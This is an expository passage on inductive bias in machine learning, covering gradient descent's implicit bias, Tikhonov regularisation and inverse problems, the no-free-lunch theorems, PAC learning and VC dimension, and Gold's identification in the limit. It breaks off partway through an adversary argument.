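When many solutions fit, a common choice is the *minimum-norm solution*, the one closest to zero. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ = 2 has the solution (1 + t, 1 − t) for every number t. Its squared distance from zero is (1 + t)² + (1 − t)² = 2 + 2t², which is smallest when t = 0, so the minimum-norm solution is (1, 1).

Choosing the smallest solution is an inductive bias, and the result depends on the arbitrary choice of units. If we record x₂ in units ten times as large, so that x₂ = 10z, the equation x₁ + x₂ = 2 becomes x₁ + 10z = 2. The smallest pair (x₁, z) then corresponds to x₁ ≈ 0.02 and x₂ ≈ 1.98 in the old units.

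A program can make the same choice even if no one asked for it. *Gradient descent*, the method behind most training of neural networks, starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here the squared error is (x₁ + x₂ − 2)², and its slope is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with respect to both x₁ and x₂. Every step therefore changes both numbers by the same amount and leaves the difference x₁ − x₂ unchanged. If the program starts from (0, 0), the difference stays at 0 and it ends at (1, 1). If it starts from (3, 0), the difference stays at 3. With steps of one-tenth of the slope, it moves to (2.8, −0.2), then to (2.68, −0.32), and settles at (2.5, −0.5). Both answers fit perfectly, and the program reaches different ones only because it starts from different points.

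The point (2.5, −0.5) is the solution nearest to (3, 0). Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, explain why the search finds the nearest solution in any linear model with more unknown coefficients than observations. Each step is a combination of the observed inputs, so the search never moves in a direction perpendicular to all of them. If it reaches a perfect fit, that fit is the one nearest its starting point, whatever the step size and even if each step uses only a random part of the data.

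A different algorithm can have a different bias. Gunasekar and colleagues consider the single observation x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 and a search that starts at (1, 1). Gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2). A method that multiplies the coefficients at each step instead of adding to them ends at (0.5, 0.25). These results are exact for linear models, which Gunasekar and colleagues offer as a first step towards understanding the more complicated case of neural networks.

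### Tikhonov's remedy for instability

Now suppose there are two equations:

x₁ + x₂ = 2
x₁ + 1.001x₂ = 2.001

Subtracting the upper equation from the lower gives 0.001x₂ = 0.001, so the only solution is (1, 1). If the last reading changes from 2.001 to 2.003, the subtraction gives 0.001x₂ = 0.003, and the only solution is (−1, 3). A change of one part in a thousand in the data reverses the sign of x₁ and triples x₂. The problem still meets all three of Hadamard's conditions, because when a finite system of linear equations has a unique solution, that solution varies continuously with the data. Mathematicians call a problem this sensitive to its data *ill-conditioned*, and in practice it is as troublesome as an ill-posed one.

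The standard remedy dates from the early 1960s and bears the name of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, although Phillips published the idea at about the same time. It replaces the demand for a perfect fit with a compromise between fit and size. One looks for the f that minimises

‖Af − g‖² + λ‖f‖².

The double bars denote length, so ‖Af − g‖² is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual readings, and ‖f‖² is the squared distance of the solution from zero. The positive number λ, the *regularisation parameter*, sets how much weight ‖f‖² gets relative to ‖Af − g‖².

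At the minimum, the slope of the whole expression is zero. The slope of the misfit is 2A*(Af − g), where A* is the *adjoint* of A (for a table of coefficients, the same table with its rows and columns swapped). The slope of the penalty is 2λf. Setting their sum to zero and halving it gives

A*Af + λf = A*g.

Collecting the terms in f gives (A*A + λI)f = A*g, where I is the map that leaves f as it is. Hence

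f = (A*A + λI)⁻¹A*g.

The inverse in this formula always exists, because ‖Af‖² + λ‖f‖² is positive for every nonzero f, so the map being inverted sends no nonzero f to zero. The formula therefore gives exactly one solution, which varies continuously with the data. For the single equation x₁ + x₂ = 2, it sets both unknowns to 2/(2 + λ), and the solution approaches the minimum-norm solution (1, 1) as λ goes to zero.

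For the pair of equations with λ = 0.01, the formula amounts to solving

2.01x₁ + 2.001x₂ = 4.001
2.001x₁ + 2.012001x₂ = 4.003001,

which gives about (0.997, 0.998). Changing the last reading to 2.003 now hardly matters:

| λ | Answer if the last reading is 2.001 | Answer if it is 2.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| 0.01 | (0.997, 0.998) | (0.998, 0.998) |
| 1 | (0.800, 0.800) | (0.800, 0.801) |
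| 10 | (0.286, 0.286) | (0.286, 0.286) |

The readings respond strongly when x₁ and x₂ move together (strength σ ≈ 2) and barely when they move in opposite directions (σ ≈ 0.0005). Ordinary inversion divides by σ, which multiplies any error in the weak direction by about 2,000. Bednarski and Roith show that Tikhonov's formula multiplies by σ/(σ² + λ) instead. With λ = 0.01, this factor is about 0.05 in the weak direction and still almost exactly ½ in the strong direction.

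The method also introduces a systematic error, visible in the table. Even with perfect readings, it pulls the answer towards zero, and the pull grows with λ. In the weak direction it removes nearly everything, whether signal or noise. If the true solution is (−1, 3) and the reading of 2.003 is exact, the method with λ = 0.01 still returns roughly (1, 1). Anyone who uses it is therefore assuming that the large solution came from noise.

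If the unknowns and the measurement errors each follow a bell curve centred on zero, Tikhonov's answer is the most probable one given the data. The right λ is then the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the unknowns. A λ of 0.01 therefore suits someone who expects errors about a tenth the size of the unknowns.

As measurements improve, λ should shrink, though not too quickly. The factor σ/(σ² + λ) is at most 1/(2√λ), so if the total error in the data is at most δ, its effect on the answer is at most δ/(2√λ). The answer converges to the minimum-norm solution if λ and δ/√λ both go to zero. Setting λ = δ meets both conditions, but λ = δ² fails the second because the bound stays at ½ however small δ becomes. Bednarski and Roith also quote a theorem, proved by Bakushinskii in 1984, that for an ill-posed problem, no rule that picks λ from the noisy data alone, without knowledge of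 δ, can guarantee convergence for every possible error.

### Reading a function off at a few points

De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005), in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*, put learning into this framework. The unknown cause is a function f, the rule that the learner is after. The forward map is the *sampling operator*, which reads off the values of f at the observed inputs:

Aₓf = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)).

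The learner receives the values of f at the observed inputs, with noise added, as a list of outputs y, and has to recover f. The null space of the sampling operator contains every function in the model class that is zero at all the observed inputs. If those inputs are 1, 2 and 3, c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is such a function for any constant c. Adding it to a curve through the three data points gives another curve through the same points, so infinitely many curves fit and Hadamard's uniqueness condition fails.

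*Regularised least squares*, a standard learning method, picks the function that minimises

(1/n) Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

If the definition of length for data vectors includes the division by n, the average squared misfit is ‖Aₓf − y‖². Minimizing this misfit plus the penalty λ‖f‖² is therefore Tikhonov's method, and the solution is f = (Aₓ*Aₓ + λI)⁻¹Aₓ*y. The functions come from a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a model class with its own measure of length ‖f‖, in which two functions have similar values at every input if their difference has small length. In many such spaces, wigglier functions have greater length, so the penalty favours smooth ones.

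Restricting the model class can also keep the fitted function stable. In the lecture *Learning as the Prototypical Inverse Problem*, Poggio (2014) notes that a tenth-degree polynomial fitted exactly to ten points changes greatly when the points move slightly, while a lower-degree polynomial hardly changes.

The similarity between the two kinds of algorithm was well known before 2005. De Vito and colleagues added an account of what the calculation is supposed to approximate, which is the learning problem as it would be if the training distribution were fully known. A stable solution of Aₓf = y is of little interest in itself, because it concerns only the inputs in the sample. They write the full problem as Af = g, where g(x) is the average output at input x. The map A leaves the function unchanged but measures its size differently, by its mean square over the training distribution.

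This ideal problem has at most one solution if the training distribution gives some probability to every region of inputs. Any under-determination then comes from the finite sample. A source that supplies only the inputs 1, 2 and 3 violates this condition, and no value of λ can correct for that. When the condition holds, the remaining danger is instability, because two functions can be nearly equal in mean square yet far apart in the length ‖f‖.

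The choice of λ for a given number of examples n must balance two errors. The *sample error* comes from having n examples instead of the whole distribution, and De Vito and colleagues bound it by a constant times 1/(λ√n). The *approximation error* comes from the penalty and vanishes only as λ goes to zero. If λ is fixed, the sample error vanishes as n grows, but the approximation error remains. If λ = 1/n, the bound on the sample error grows like √n. The proof works if λ falls like 1/nᵇ for some b between 0 and ½. With b = ¼, λ and 1/(λ√n) are both 0.1 for ten thousand examples and both 0.01 for a hundred million. Here n provides the information about the noise level that Bakushinskii's theorem requires.

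The limit of ½ is partly due to the method of proof. An earlier bound by Zhang, which De Vito and colleagues quote, shrinks like 1/(λn) and would let λ fall almost as fast as 1/n. A more serious limitation is that the approximation error can vanish arbitrarily slowly. The theorem shows that the learner converges as the number of examples grows, but guarantees for a given number of examples need further assumptions about g or the training distribution.

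### Predicting the readings and finding the cause

The quantity that converges in this theorem is the *residual*, the distance between Af and the best prediction that the model class allows. In learning, the squared residual equals the learner's expected squared error on new cases minus the lowest error achievable in the class. Researchers on inverse problems usually study the *reconstruction error* instead, the distance between f and the true function, measured in the length ‖f‖.

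A solution can have a small residual and still have a large reconstruction error. In the earlier pair of equations, the truth is (−1, 3) and Tikhonov's answer is about (0.998, 0.998). That answer predicts readings of 1.996 and 1.997 instead of 2 and 2.003, so the predictions are off by less than 0.01, but both unknowns are off by about 2. The same happens with functions. If the learned function differs from the true one by a low, fast ripple, like the one in the car's position record, its predictions are nearly right but its slope can be far off, which makes the reconstruction error large if ‖f‖ takes slopes into account.

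In the spaces that De Vito and colleagues use, a small reconstruction error guarantees a small error at every input, and therefore a small residual. The residual only averages the error over the training distribution, so it can be small even when the error at some inputs is large.

Reconstruction also requires more of the data than prediction does. *Learning, Regularization and Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, an earlier paper by Rosasco, Caponnetto and colleagues, bounds the effect of sampling noise on each error separately. At λ = 0.01, the bound for the reconstruction error is twenty times the bound for the residual, and the ratio grows as λ shrinks. By these bounds, λ has to fall more slowly than 1/n^(1/3) for reconstruction and more slowly than 1/n^(1/2) for prediction. Unlike prediction, reconstruction also requires the class to contain a best function. Continuous functions, for example,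 can come arbitrarily close, on average, to a rule with a sudden jump, so they can predict well even though none of them equals the rule.

In CT, a falling residual can be misleading, because the reconstruction error may be rising at the same time. Yuluo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Projection-Volume Fidelity Divergence*, reconstructed three small objects (a walnut, a pinecone and a seashell) from between 10 and 25 X-ray directions, using a program that represents an object as a cloud of adjustable blobs. Over 30,000 training steps, the fit to the X-ray readings kept improving, but the match to the actual object peaked early and then declined. Meanwhile, the share of blobs stretched to more than fifty times their own thickness rose from 0.76% at step 2,000 to 6.53% at the end. These needle-shaped blobs reduce the misfit along particular rays without corresponding to anything in the object.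 Reconstructions improved when blobs were switched off at random early in training and no new ones were added once their number had levelled off. With 25 directions, the improvement was modest, equivalent to cutting the squared error by about 18%.

Neural networks trained on earlier scans can fill in what the readings do not determine, sometimes wrongly. Schönlieb and Shumaylov show a scan from a limited range of angles in which such a network drew structures that were not there, although it scored better than its competitors on standard measures of image quality. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) treats these hallucinations as an intrinsic property of ill-posed problems, tied to the null space, and not merely as a defect of particular networks. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to let the network change only the null-space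 part of the picture so that the result still agrees with the readings. This keeps the residual small, but the readings cannot be used to check anything the network adds. The same paper notes that a proper correction for one class of images may look like a hallucination in another.

### Where the analogy is loose

A CT engineer chooses where the rays go, knows the forward map, and usually has an estimate of the noise. A learner has none of these advantages. Its inputs arrive at random, so the sampling operator is random, and the ideal map A depends on an unknown training distribution. De Vito and colleagues therefore had to treat the random sampling of inputs as a kind of noise, alongside the errors in the outputs. They could bound this noise only with high probability, which leaves a small chance that an unrepresentative sample leads to a large error.

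Guastavino and Benvenuto (2018), in *On the connection between supervised learning and linear inverse problems*, showed that learning a function and solving a linear inverse problem are the same approximation problem when the data are complete. The two problems differ when the data are a finite sample, and the best achievable rate of convergence is then worse for learning. A single learning problem also corresponds to a family of inverse problems whose hidden causes are rotated versions of one another, so even learning the function perfectly does not determine the hidden cause.

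The equivalence De Vito and colleagues proved also covers only squared error. Other ways of scoring mistakes lead to nonlinear inverse problems, for which much less theory exists.

The word "cause" fits learning even less well. A scanner certainly has a body in it, but a set of examples may have no learnable rule behind it. Poggio gives the example of a learner who has to predict telephone numbers from names. More telephone books would not improve the predictions, but Tikhonov's method would still return a unique and stable answer.

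## Why assumptions are needed and when they make finite data enough

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published results, now known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which imply that prediction is no better than random guessing when averaged over all possible worlds, with each counted equally. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether all worlds should count equally and what a learner can achieve by assuming something about the world.

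### Counting the possible worlds

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorems with someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from earlier mornings whether it will be tasty. Each bowl is either tasty or bad, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories over three mornings. A prediction method must give a guess in seven situations: the first morning, the second morning after a tasty or a bad bowl, and the third morning after each of the four possible pairs of bowls. With two possible guesses in each situation, there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. Some look sensible, such as predicting the same as yesterday, and others look perverse, such as predicting the opposite.

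All 128 methods have the same distribution of errors across the eight histories. For any given method, exactly one history produces each pattern of hits and misses. To produce hit, miss, hit, for example, the first bowl must match the method's first guess. That bowl determines the second guess, which the second bowl must contradict, and the third bowl must then match the third guess. The eight histories therefore correspond one to one with the eight patterns. One pattern has no misses, three have one, three have two, and one has three, so every method has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three, and 1 in one. Its average error is 1/2, the same as for guessing by coin toss.

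The same counting applies when the learner predicts from features instead of from the past. Suppose a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and that each of these eight kinds is either always tasty or never tasty. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight kinds. Once the learner has tasted six of them, four labellings remain, because each of the two untasted kinds could still be tasty or not. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it is right about both in one labelling, right about only one in two labellings, and wrong about both in the fourth. Its average error over these labellings is again 1/2, even if all six bowls it tasted were bad.

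*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies this to a Bayesian who tries to avoid any inductive bias by giving every labelling the same probability. In the oatmeal example, each labelling starts with a probability of 1/256. After six bowls, the four labellings that still fit each have a probability of 1/4. Each untasted kind is tasty in two of them, so the Bayesian still gives it an even chance of being tasty, as before any tasting. Frequentist statisticians, who do not use prior probabilities, instead introduce a bias by proposing particular hypotheses to test one after another.

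### What the average assumes

Wolpert took his results to mean that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". His favourite illustration compares *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning methods, with *anti-cross-validation*. In cross-validation, the user sets part of the data aside, trains each method on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the part set aside. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two procedures make the same number of mistakes on inputs outside the data.

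Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this average already assumes that learning is impossible. Counting all labellings equally treats each label as an independent toss of a fair coin, so the labels a learner has seen contain no information about the rest. With twenty yes-or-no features, for example, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of bowl. A learner who had tasted all but one of them and liked every one would still have only even odds of liking the last. It is therefore true but unsurprising that all methods do equally well under this assumption.

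The no-free-lunch result also holds for some unequal weightings of the possible worlds, and this is sometimes offered in its defence. But Rao and colleagues showed that it holds only for unequal weightings that keep a certain symmetry.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald extend the objection by asking what it means for a possible world to have a probability. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, then making them equal needs a defence, and philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that ignorance requires equal probabilities. If they are physical chances, nobody has described a process that selects worlds. Either way, Wolpert has to justify the equal weights before he can conclude that algorithms are equivalent.

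### A version without the average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead propose the weaker claim that there is no universal learner, meaning that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such method does well.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a version of this claim for problems with two labels in *Understanding Machine Learning*. In their setup, there are 2m equally likely inputs and the learner receives m examples, so it sees at most half of the inputs. For any unseen input, the possible labellings form pairs that differ only at that input. The learner receives the same examples under both labellings in a pair, so it makes the same prediction for that input, which is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, its error on unseen inputs is therefore 1/2. Since at least half of the inputs are unseen, its average error over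 all inputs is at least 1/4.

Because this learner's expected error averages at least 1/4 over the labellings, it must be at least 1/4 for some labelling. Another learner that ignores the data and always outputs this labelling makes no errors when that labelling is correct. The proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, so it doesn't require them to be equally probable.

An expected error of 1/4 also means that the learner's error is at least 1/8 for at least one training sample in seven. If fewer samples led to an error that large, the average would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

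The proof uses a source that spreads its cases evenly over the inputs, but real sources seldom do. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the original theorem no longer holds for a source known to have a small Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its cases. For instance, if 99% of all bowls belong to ten common kinds, a learner that memorises those ten will be right at least 99% of the time, even though it has learned nothing about the rare kinds.

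The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no machine for predicting the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s can be the best. For any such machine, one can construct a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the machine predicts. The machine is always wrong on this sequence, but a second machine that runs the first and reverses its answers is always right. Putnam added that one can always build a machine that handles both this sequence and every sequence the first machine could handle.

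Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows that a prediction method also fails on vastly more sequences than it succeeds on. Here, a method succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. After that point its predictions supply every remaining digit, so the digits up to that point determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite openings (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), so a given method succeeds on only countably many sequences. It fails on the uncountably many others.

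### Justification relative to a model class

These results concern fixed rules that turn data into predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning methods are not such rules, because they require a model class as well as data. *Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, picks the model in a given class that makes the fewest errors on the examples. The user supplies the class, and with it the inductive bias. Bayesian updating similarly requires a prior probability distribution.

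For such a method, they argue, it makes sense to ask only how well it uses the class it receives. Here learning theory has an answer. If the class contains |H| models and the n examples are independent draws from the source that will also supply the new cases, the expected error of the chosen model exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

√(ln|H| / 2n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, this is less than 0.02, whatever the truth may be. A user who perversely picks the model with the *most* errors on the examples gets equally close to the worst model in the class. Given a class, then, there is a good reason to prefer the usual method to its opposite, and nobody has found conditions that would favour the opposite.

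This is compatible with Wolpert's average. If each label is set by a coin toss and there are very many inputs, the best and the worst of 1,000 models are both wrong about half the time. The usual method still gets close to the best model, but doing so gains almost nothing. The guarantee is valuable only if the class contains a good model, and no theorem can establish that it does.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore call the justification *model-relative*. They follow philosophers such as Elliott Sober, who accept that every inductive inference needs some assumption but deny that they all need the same one. An investigator then has to defend a specific claim about oatmeal rather than a general claim that nature is uniform, which is more manageable and closer to what scientists argue about. But the specific claim will usually rest on earlier observations and further assumptions, and Sterkenburg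 and Grünwald admit that tracing these back far enough leads to Hume's problem again.

### Wolpert's answer

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) replies that he never advocated equal weights and uses them only as a tool. His main claim is that observing regularities in the real world is not enough to dismiss the theorems. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and a method is right 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. Its opposite has the reverse record. If both worlds are equally probable, each method is right half the time. If the first world has a probability of 0.8, the method is right 74% of the time and its opposite 26%, but if the second world has that probability, the figures are reversed. Knowing only that the probabilities are unequal therefore does not help anyone choose between the methods. Wolpert proves a general version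 of this result: averaged over all possible weightings of the worlds, all methods perform equally well. A method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the actual weighting.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald had answered an earlier form of this argument by saying that averaging equally over weightings only repeats the original assumption one level up. That is a good reply to the conclusion that all methods are equivalent, but it does not affect Wolpert's more modest claim that anyone who recommends a method must assume something that favours it. The two sides hardly disagree on that claim, since a model class is such an assumption.

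They differ more over the guarantees of learning theory. One of Wolpert's two complaints is that the guarantees count errors on inputs the learner has already seen. This usually makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that leaving out the seen inputs changes the expected error by less than about one in a million if inputs have 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely and there are fewer than a million examples.

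Wolpert's other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that the guarantees are "backwards". They hold the truth fixed and average over the data sets that the learner might have received, although the learner already has the data and is trying to find the truth. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, agrees that a guarantee with a probability of 99% before the data arrive does not imply that the model chosen afterwards is 99% likely to be good. Concluding that the chosen model is good takes a further step that is reasonable but not part of the theorem. One such step is the statistician Ronald Fisher's argument that either the conclusion is true or something very unusual has happened.

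Wolpert does not want scientists to give up cross-validation. He remarks that they dispute almost every other inductive bias but never this one, and that nobody has stated the assumption behind it mathematically. He speculates that comparing methods world by world might justify it, since cross-validation may beat its opposite by a wide margin in some worlds and not lose by as much in any world, even if the averages are equal.

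### What a small model class buys

Abu-Mostafa's lecture *Is Learning Feasible?* (2012) addresses the same difficulty, that an unknown function can take any value outside the data, by distinguishing what is possible from what is probable. A random sample from a bin of mostly red marbles could be mostly green, but this is very unlikely if the sample is large. A model that is often wrong is likewise very unlikely to fit a long list of random examples.

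The number of models matters because each one could fit the data by chance. Abu-Mostafa compares them to coins. A fair coin tossed ten times has about a one in a thousand chance of landing heads every time. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is more than 60%. Similarly, a learner who searches a large class for a model with a perfect record may find one whose record is due to chance.

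Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a bound from this. They assume that the class H is finite, that one of its models is always right, and that the m examples are drawn independently from the same source as future cases. They use ε for the highest acceptable error rate and call a model bad if its error rate on cases from that source is above ε.

A bad model is right about any one example with a probability below 1 − ε. The probability that it is right about all m examples is therefore below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad models, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that any bad model fits all the examples is at most

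|H| e^(−εm).

If the learner accepts a probability δ of being misled, this expression must be no greater than δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Conjunctions* show how much this can reduce the data needed. A conjunction is a rule that lists features that must be present or absent and ignores the others, such as "a bowl is tasty if it is hot and does not reek". With three features, there are 3³ = 27 conjunctions, compared with 256 labellings of the eight kinds of bowl. Suppose a hot, dull, fresh bowl is tasty, and so is a hot, bright, reeking one. A conjunction that accepts both cannot mention colour or smell, so it either requires heat or requires nothing. If a cold bowl is then found not to be tasty, only "tasty if hot" remains. These three examples determine the labels of all eight kinds of bowl, whereas a learner that allows every labelling would still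 have 32 to choose from.

With twenty features there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. For an error rate of at most 5% and a 1% risk of being misled, the formula gives

(21.97 + 4.61) / 0.05 ≈ 532

examples, although there are more than a million kinds of bowl. The number of models enters only through its logarithm, so the requirement grows slowly. With forty features, the number of conjunctions is squared, but 971 examples are enough. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.01% costs only 92 more examples than the original 532.

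The formula does not help a learner that allows every labelling of the twenty features. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 such labellings, so the formula requires about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of kinds of bowl. A better calculation would not help either, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that for any learner with fewer than 524,288 examples, there is a labelling and a source for which its error is at least 1/8 in one sample out of seven.

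### Many models fit, and nearly all the time they agree

The bound applies to every model that fits the data, however the learner chooses among them. With a probability of at least 99%, every conjunction that fits all 532 examples is wrong about at most 5% of new cases, so any two of them disagree about at most 10% of new cases.

The examples may not single out one conjunction. Suppose the true rule is "hot and does not reek", and every bowl from a certain kitchen has ten of the other features, such as being uncracked. Adding any combination of these ten features to the rule gives another conjunction that is right about every bowl from that kitchen. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules, counting the true one, and they are non-identifiable from this source because no number of its bowls can distinguish them. But a customer who always eats there can use any of them, because they all give the same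 answers about that kitchen's bowls.

### Infinite model classes and VC dimension

The formula requires a finite class, but some infinite classes are just as easy to learn. Consider the rules "tasty if cooler than a", one for every real number a. Any rule that fits must put a between the warmest tasty bowl and the coolest bad one, and as random examples accumulate, new bowls soon become unlikely to fall in that gap. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that ln(2/δ)/ε examples suffice, which is 106 for the values of ε and δ used above. A computer storing a in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ such rules, so the formula for finite classes could also be applied. It gives 980 examples, which is valid but more than necessary, and depends on how the computer stores numbers.

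Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better way to measure a model class. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of giving those inputs one of two labels, some model in the class produces exactly those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter, or infinity if it can shatter sets as large as one likes. The textbook's examples include these:

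| Model class | VC dimension | Why it is not higher |
|---|---|---|
| Everything below a threshold | 1 | Of two points, it cannot include the higher one alone |
| Everything inside an interval | 2 | Of three points, it cannot include the outer two without the middle one |
| Everything inside an upright rectangle | 4 | A rectangle around the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of five points also contains the fifth |
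| Rules based on a sine wave of adjustable frequency | infinite | There is no limit |

In the first three rows, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable quantities in the rule. This is not true in general, since the sine wave has only one adjustable quantity but can match any labels on suitably placed points. In an example that resembles the curves through three points, Sterkenburg notes that rules separating two groups of points with a polynomial have a finite VC dimension if the polynomial's degree is limited, and an infinite one if every degree is allowed.

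If a class has VC dimension at least 2m, it shatters some set of 2m inputs, meaning that it contains every labelling of them. The no-free-lunch proof then applies even when the true function is in the class, so m examples are not enough. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough.

A finite VC dimension, by contrast, limits how many labellings the class can produce. On 100 points along a line, intervals can produce 5,051 of the about 10³⁰ possible labellings. The number of labellings from a class of VC dimension d grows no faster than the dth power of the number of points. An infinite class with finite VC dimension therefore behaves much like a finite class of modest size on any finite sample.

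The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* combines these two facts. A model class is *PAC learnable*, short for "probably approximately correct", if some learner can meet any chosen ε and δ with a number of examples that one can state in advance, whatever the source of cases and whichever model in the class is the truth. According to the theorem, a class of two-label rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Any learner that picks a model with the fewest errors on the examples will then do. Apart from constant factors, the number of examples required lies between

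(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε and (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

so d takes over the role that ln|H| played for finite classes. The theorem extends to some problems with numerical answers, but not to all learning problems.

The phrase "in advance" matters because some methods, including one that copies a new case's label from its nearest neighbours among the examples, approach the lowest possible error in every world as the examples accumulate. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because these methods can approach that error arbitrarily slowly. Sterkenburg repeats the textbook's example of a learner that memorises every label it has seen and answers "no" to everything else. If the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each always has the same label, the learner's error eventually goes to zero because fewer and fewer cases are new to it, even though it never generalises.

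### Where the guarantee stops

The error rate ε is measured on cases from the training distribution. Suppose the customer with the 1,024 rules moves to another kitchen, where half the bowls are cracked and the cracks make no difference to the taste. A rule that requires an uncracked bowl now rejects half of the tasty ones, although it never made a mistake in the old kitchen. Sterkenburg counts such changes of source among the threats to a learned model's value. The examples must also be independent. If all 532 bowls come from the same pot, they provide little more information than one.

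The bound of 532 examples also assumes that the truth is in the class. Suppose a bowl is in fact tasty if it is hot *or* bright, and that all combinations of features are equally common. No conjunction expresses this rule, and the best ones, such as "tasty if hot", are wrong a quarter of the time. The textbook has a version of the bound for this situation, in which the learner only has to come within ε of the best model in the class. It requires

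2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

examples, or about 21,800 for the conjunctions. The requirement is much larger because a single error no longer eliminates a model, so the learner has to estimate and compare error rates. Even then, the guarantee only promises an error of at most 30%.

The learner can at least notice the problem. With this many examples, there is a 99% probability that every conjunction's error rate on the sample lies within 2.5 percentage points of its true rate. If even the best conjunction misclassifies a quarter of the sample, the class is probably a poor one. The learner can then try a larger class, which may contain a better model but generally needs more examples to find it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate the choice of class with papayas. Someone may expect, from experience with other fruit rather than from the theory, that tasty papayas fall within certain ranges of colour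 and softness, and so choose the class of rectangles.

Some methods succeed without relying on a small class of models. Neural networks large enough to fit random labels often generalise well on real ones. People explain this by invoking a preference for simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes that preference as a substantive assumption about which models are good.

A low error rate also does not establish which rule is true. However many bowls the first kitchen serves, a cook will not learn from them whether cracks spoil the oatmeal.

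## Why examples of a class are necessary but not sufficient to identify it

Learning exactly which things belong to a class, such as the sentences of a language, is a different task from predicting well on cases from one source. Suppose someone is thinking of a set of whole numbers, and the candidates are the even numbers, the odd numbers, the squares and all the integers. With no examples, a learner can choose among them only by its inductive bias. The example 4 rules out the odd numbers but leaves the other three candidates, since they all contain 4. One example identifies a class only if no other candidate contains it. If the even and the odd numbers were the only candidates, 4 would be enough.

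Even with only two candidate sets, more examples do not always settle which one is correct. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) compares the set of all strings of letters with the set of strings of even length. The same problem arises with the integers and the even integers. A single odd number proves that the set is all the integers, but no quantity of even numbers proves that it is only the even ones, because the next example may be odd. A learner can still guess "the even integers" until an odd number appears and then switch. If every member of the set eventually appears, this learner reaches the right answer and keeps it, although no one can say in advance how many examples that will take.

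### Gold's model

In 1967 the American computer scientist E. Mark Gold defined this kind of success precisely. The learner knows a collection of candidate sets L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which may be infinitely long. An opponent secretly picks one of them, K, and shows its members one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions. The opponent never shows a non-member and must show every member sooner or later. After each example the learner guesses a candidate, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner *identifies K in the limit* if all its guesses from some finite time onwards are right. It identifies the collection if it can do this for every K in it, whatever order the opponent chooses. (Gold called the sets "languages" because he had sentences in mind, but the members can be numbers or anything else that one can list.)

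A learner can identify any finite set of integers from examples, although there are infinitely many such sets, by always guessing exactly the set of numbers it has seen so far. If the target set K is {3, 8, 20}, the guess might go from {8} to {3, 8} and then to {3, 8, 20}, where it stays. The learner can never tell that it has finished, because it can't rule out a fourth number.

### The integers with one number missing

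Now let the candidates be the set of all integers and, for each integer n, the set of all integers except n. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, explain how an opponent can make any learner fail on this collection:

1. The opponent puts the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, and starts showing them in that order, leaving out 5.
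2. If this continued for ever, the opponent would be showing every member of "all except 5". A successful learner must therefore guess "all except 5" at some point. Suppose it does so after twenty numbers, when it has seen everything from −10 to 10 except 5.
3. The opponent now shows 5. It then picks a number it has not shown yet, say 40, and carries on in the same order, leaving out 40.
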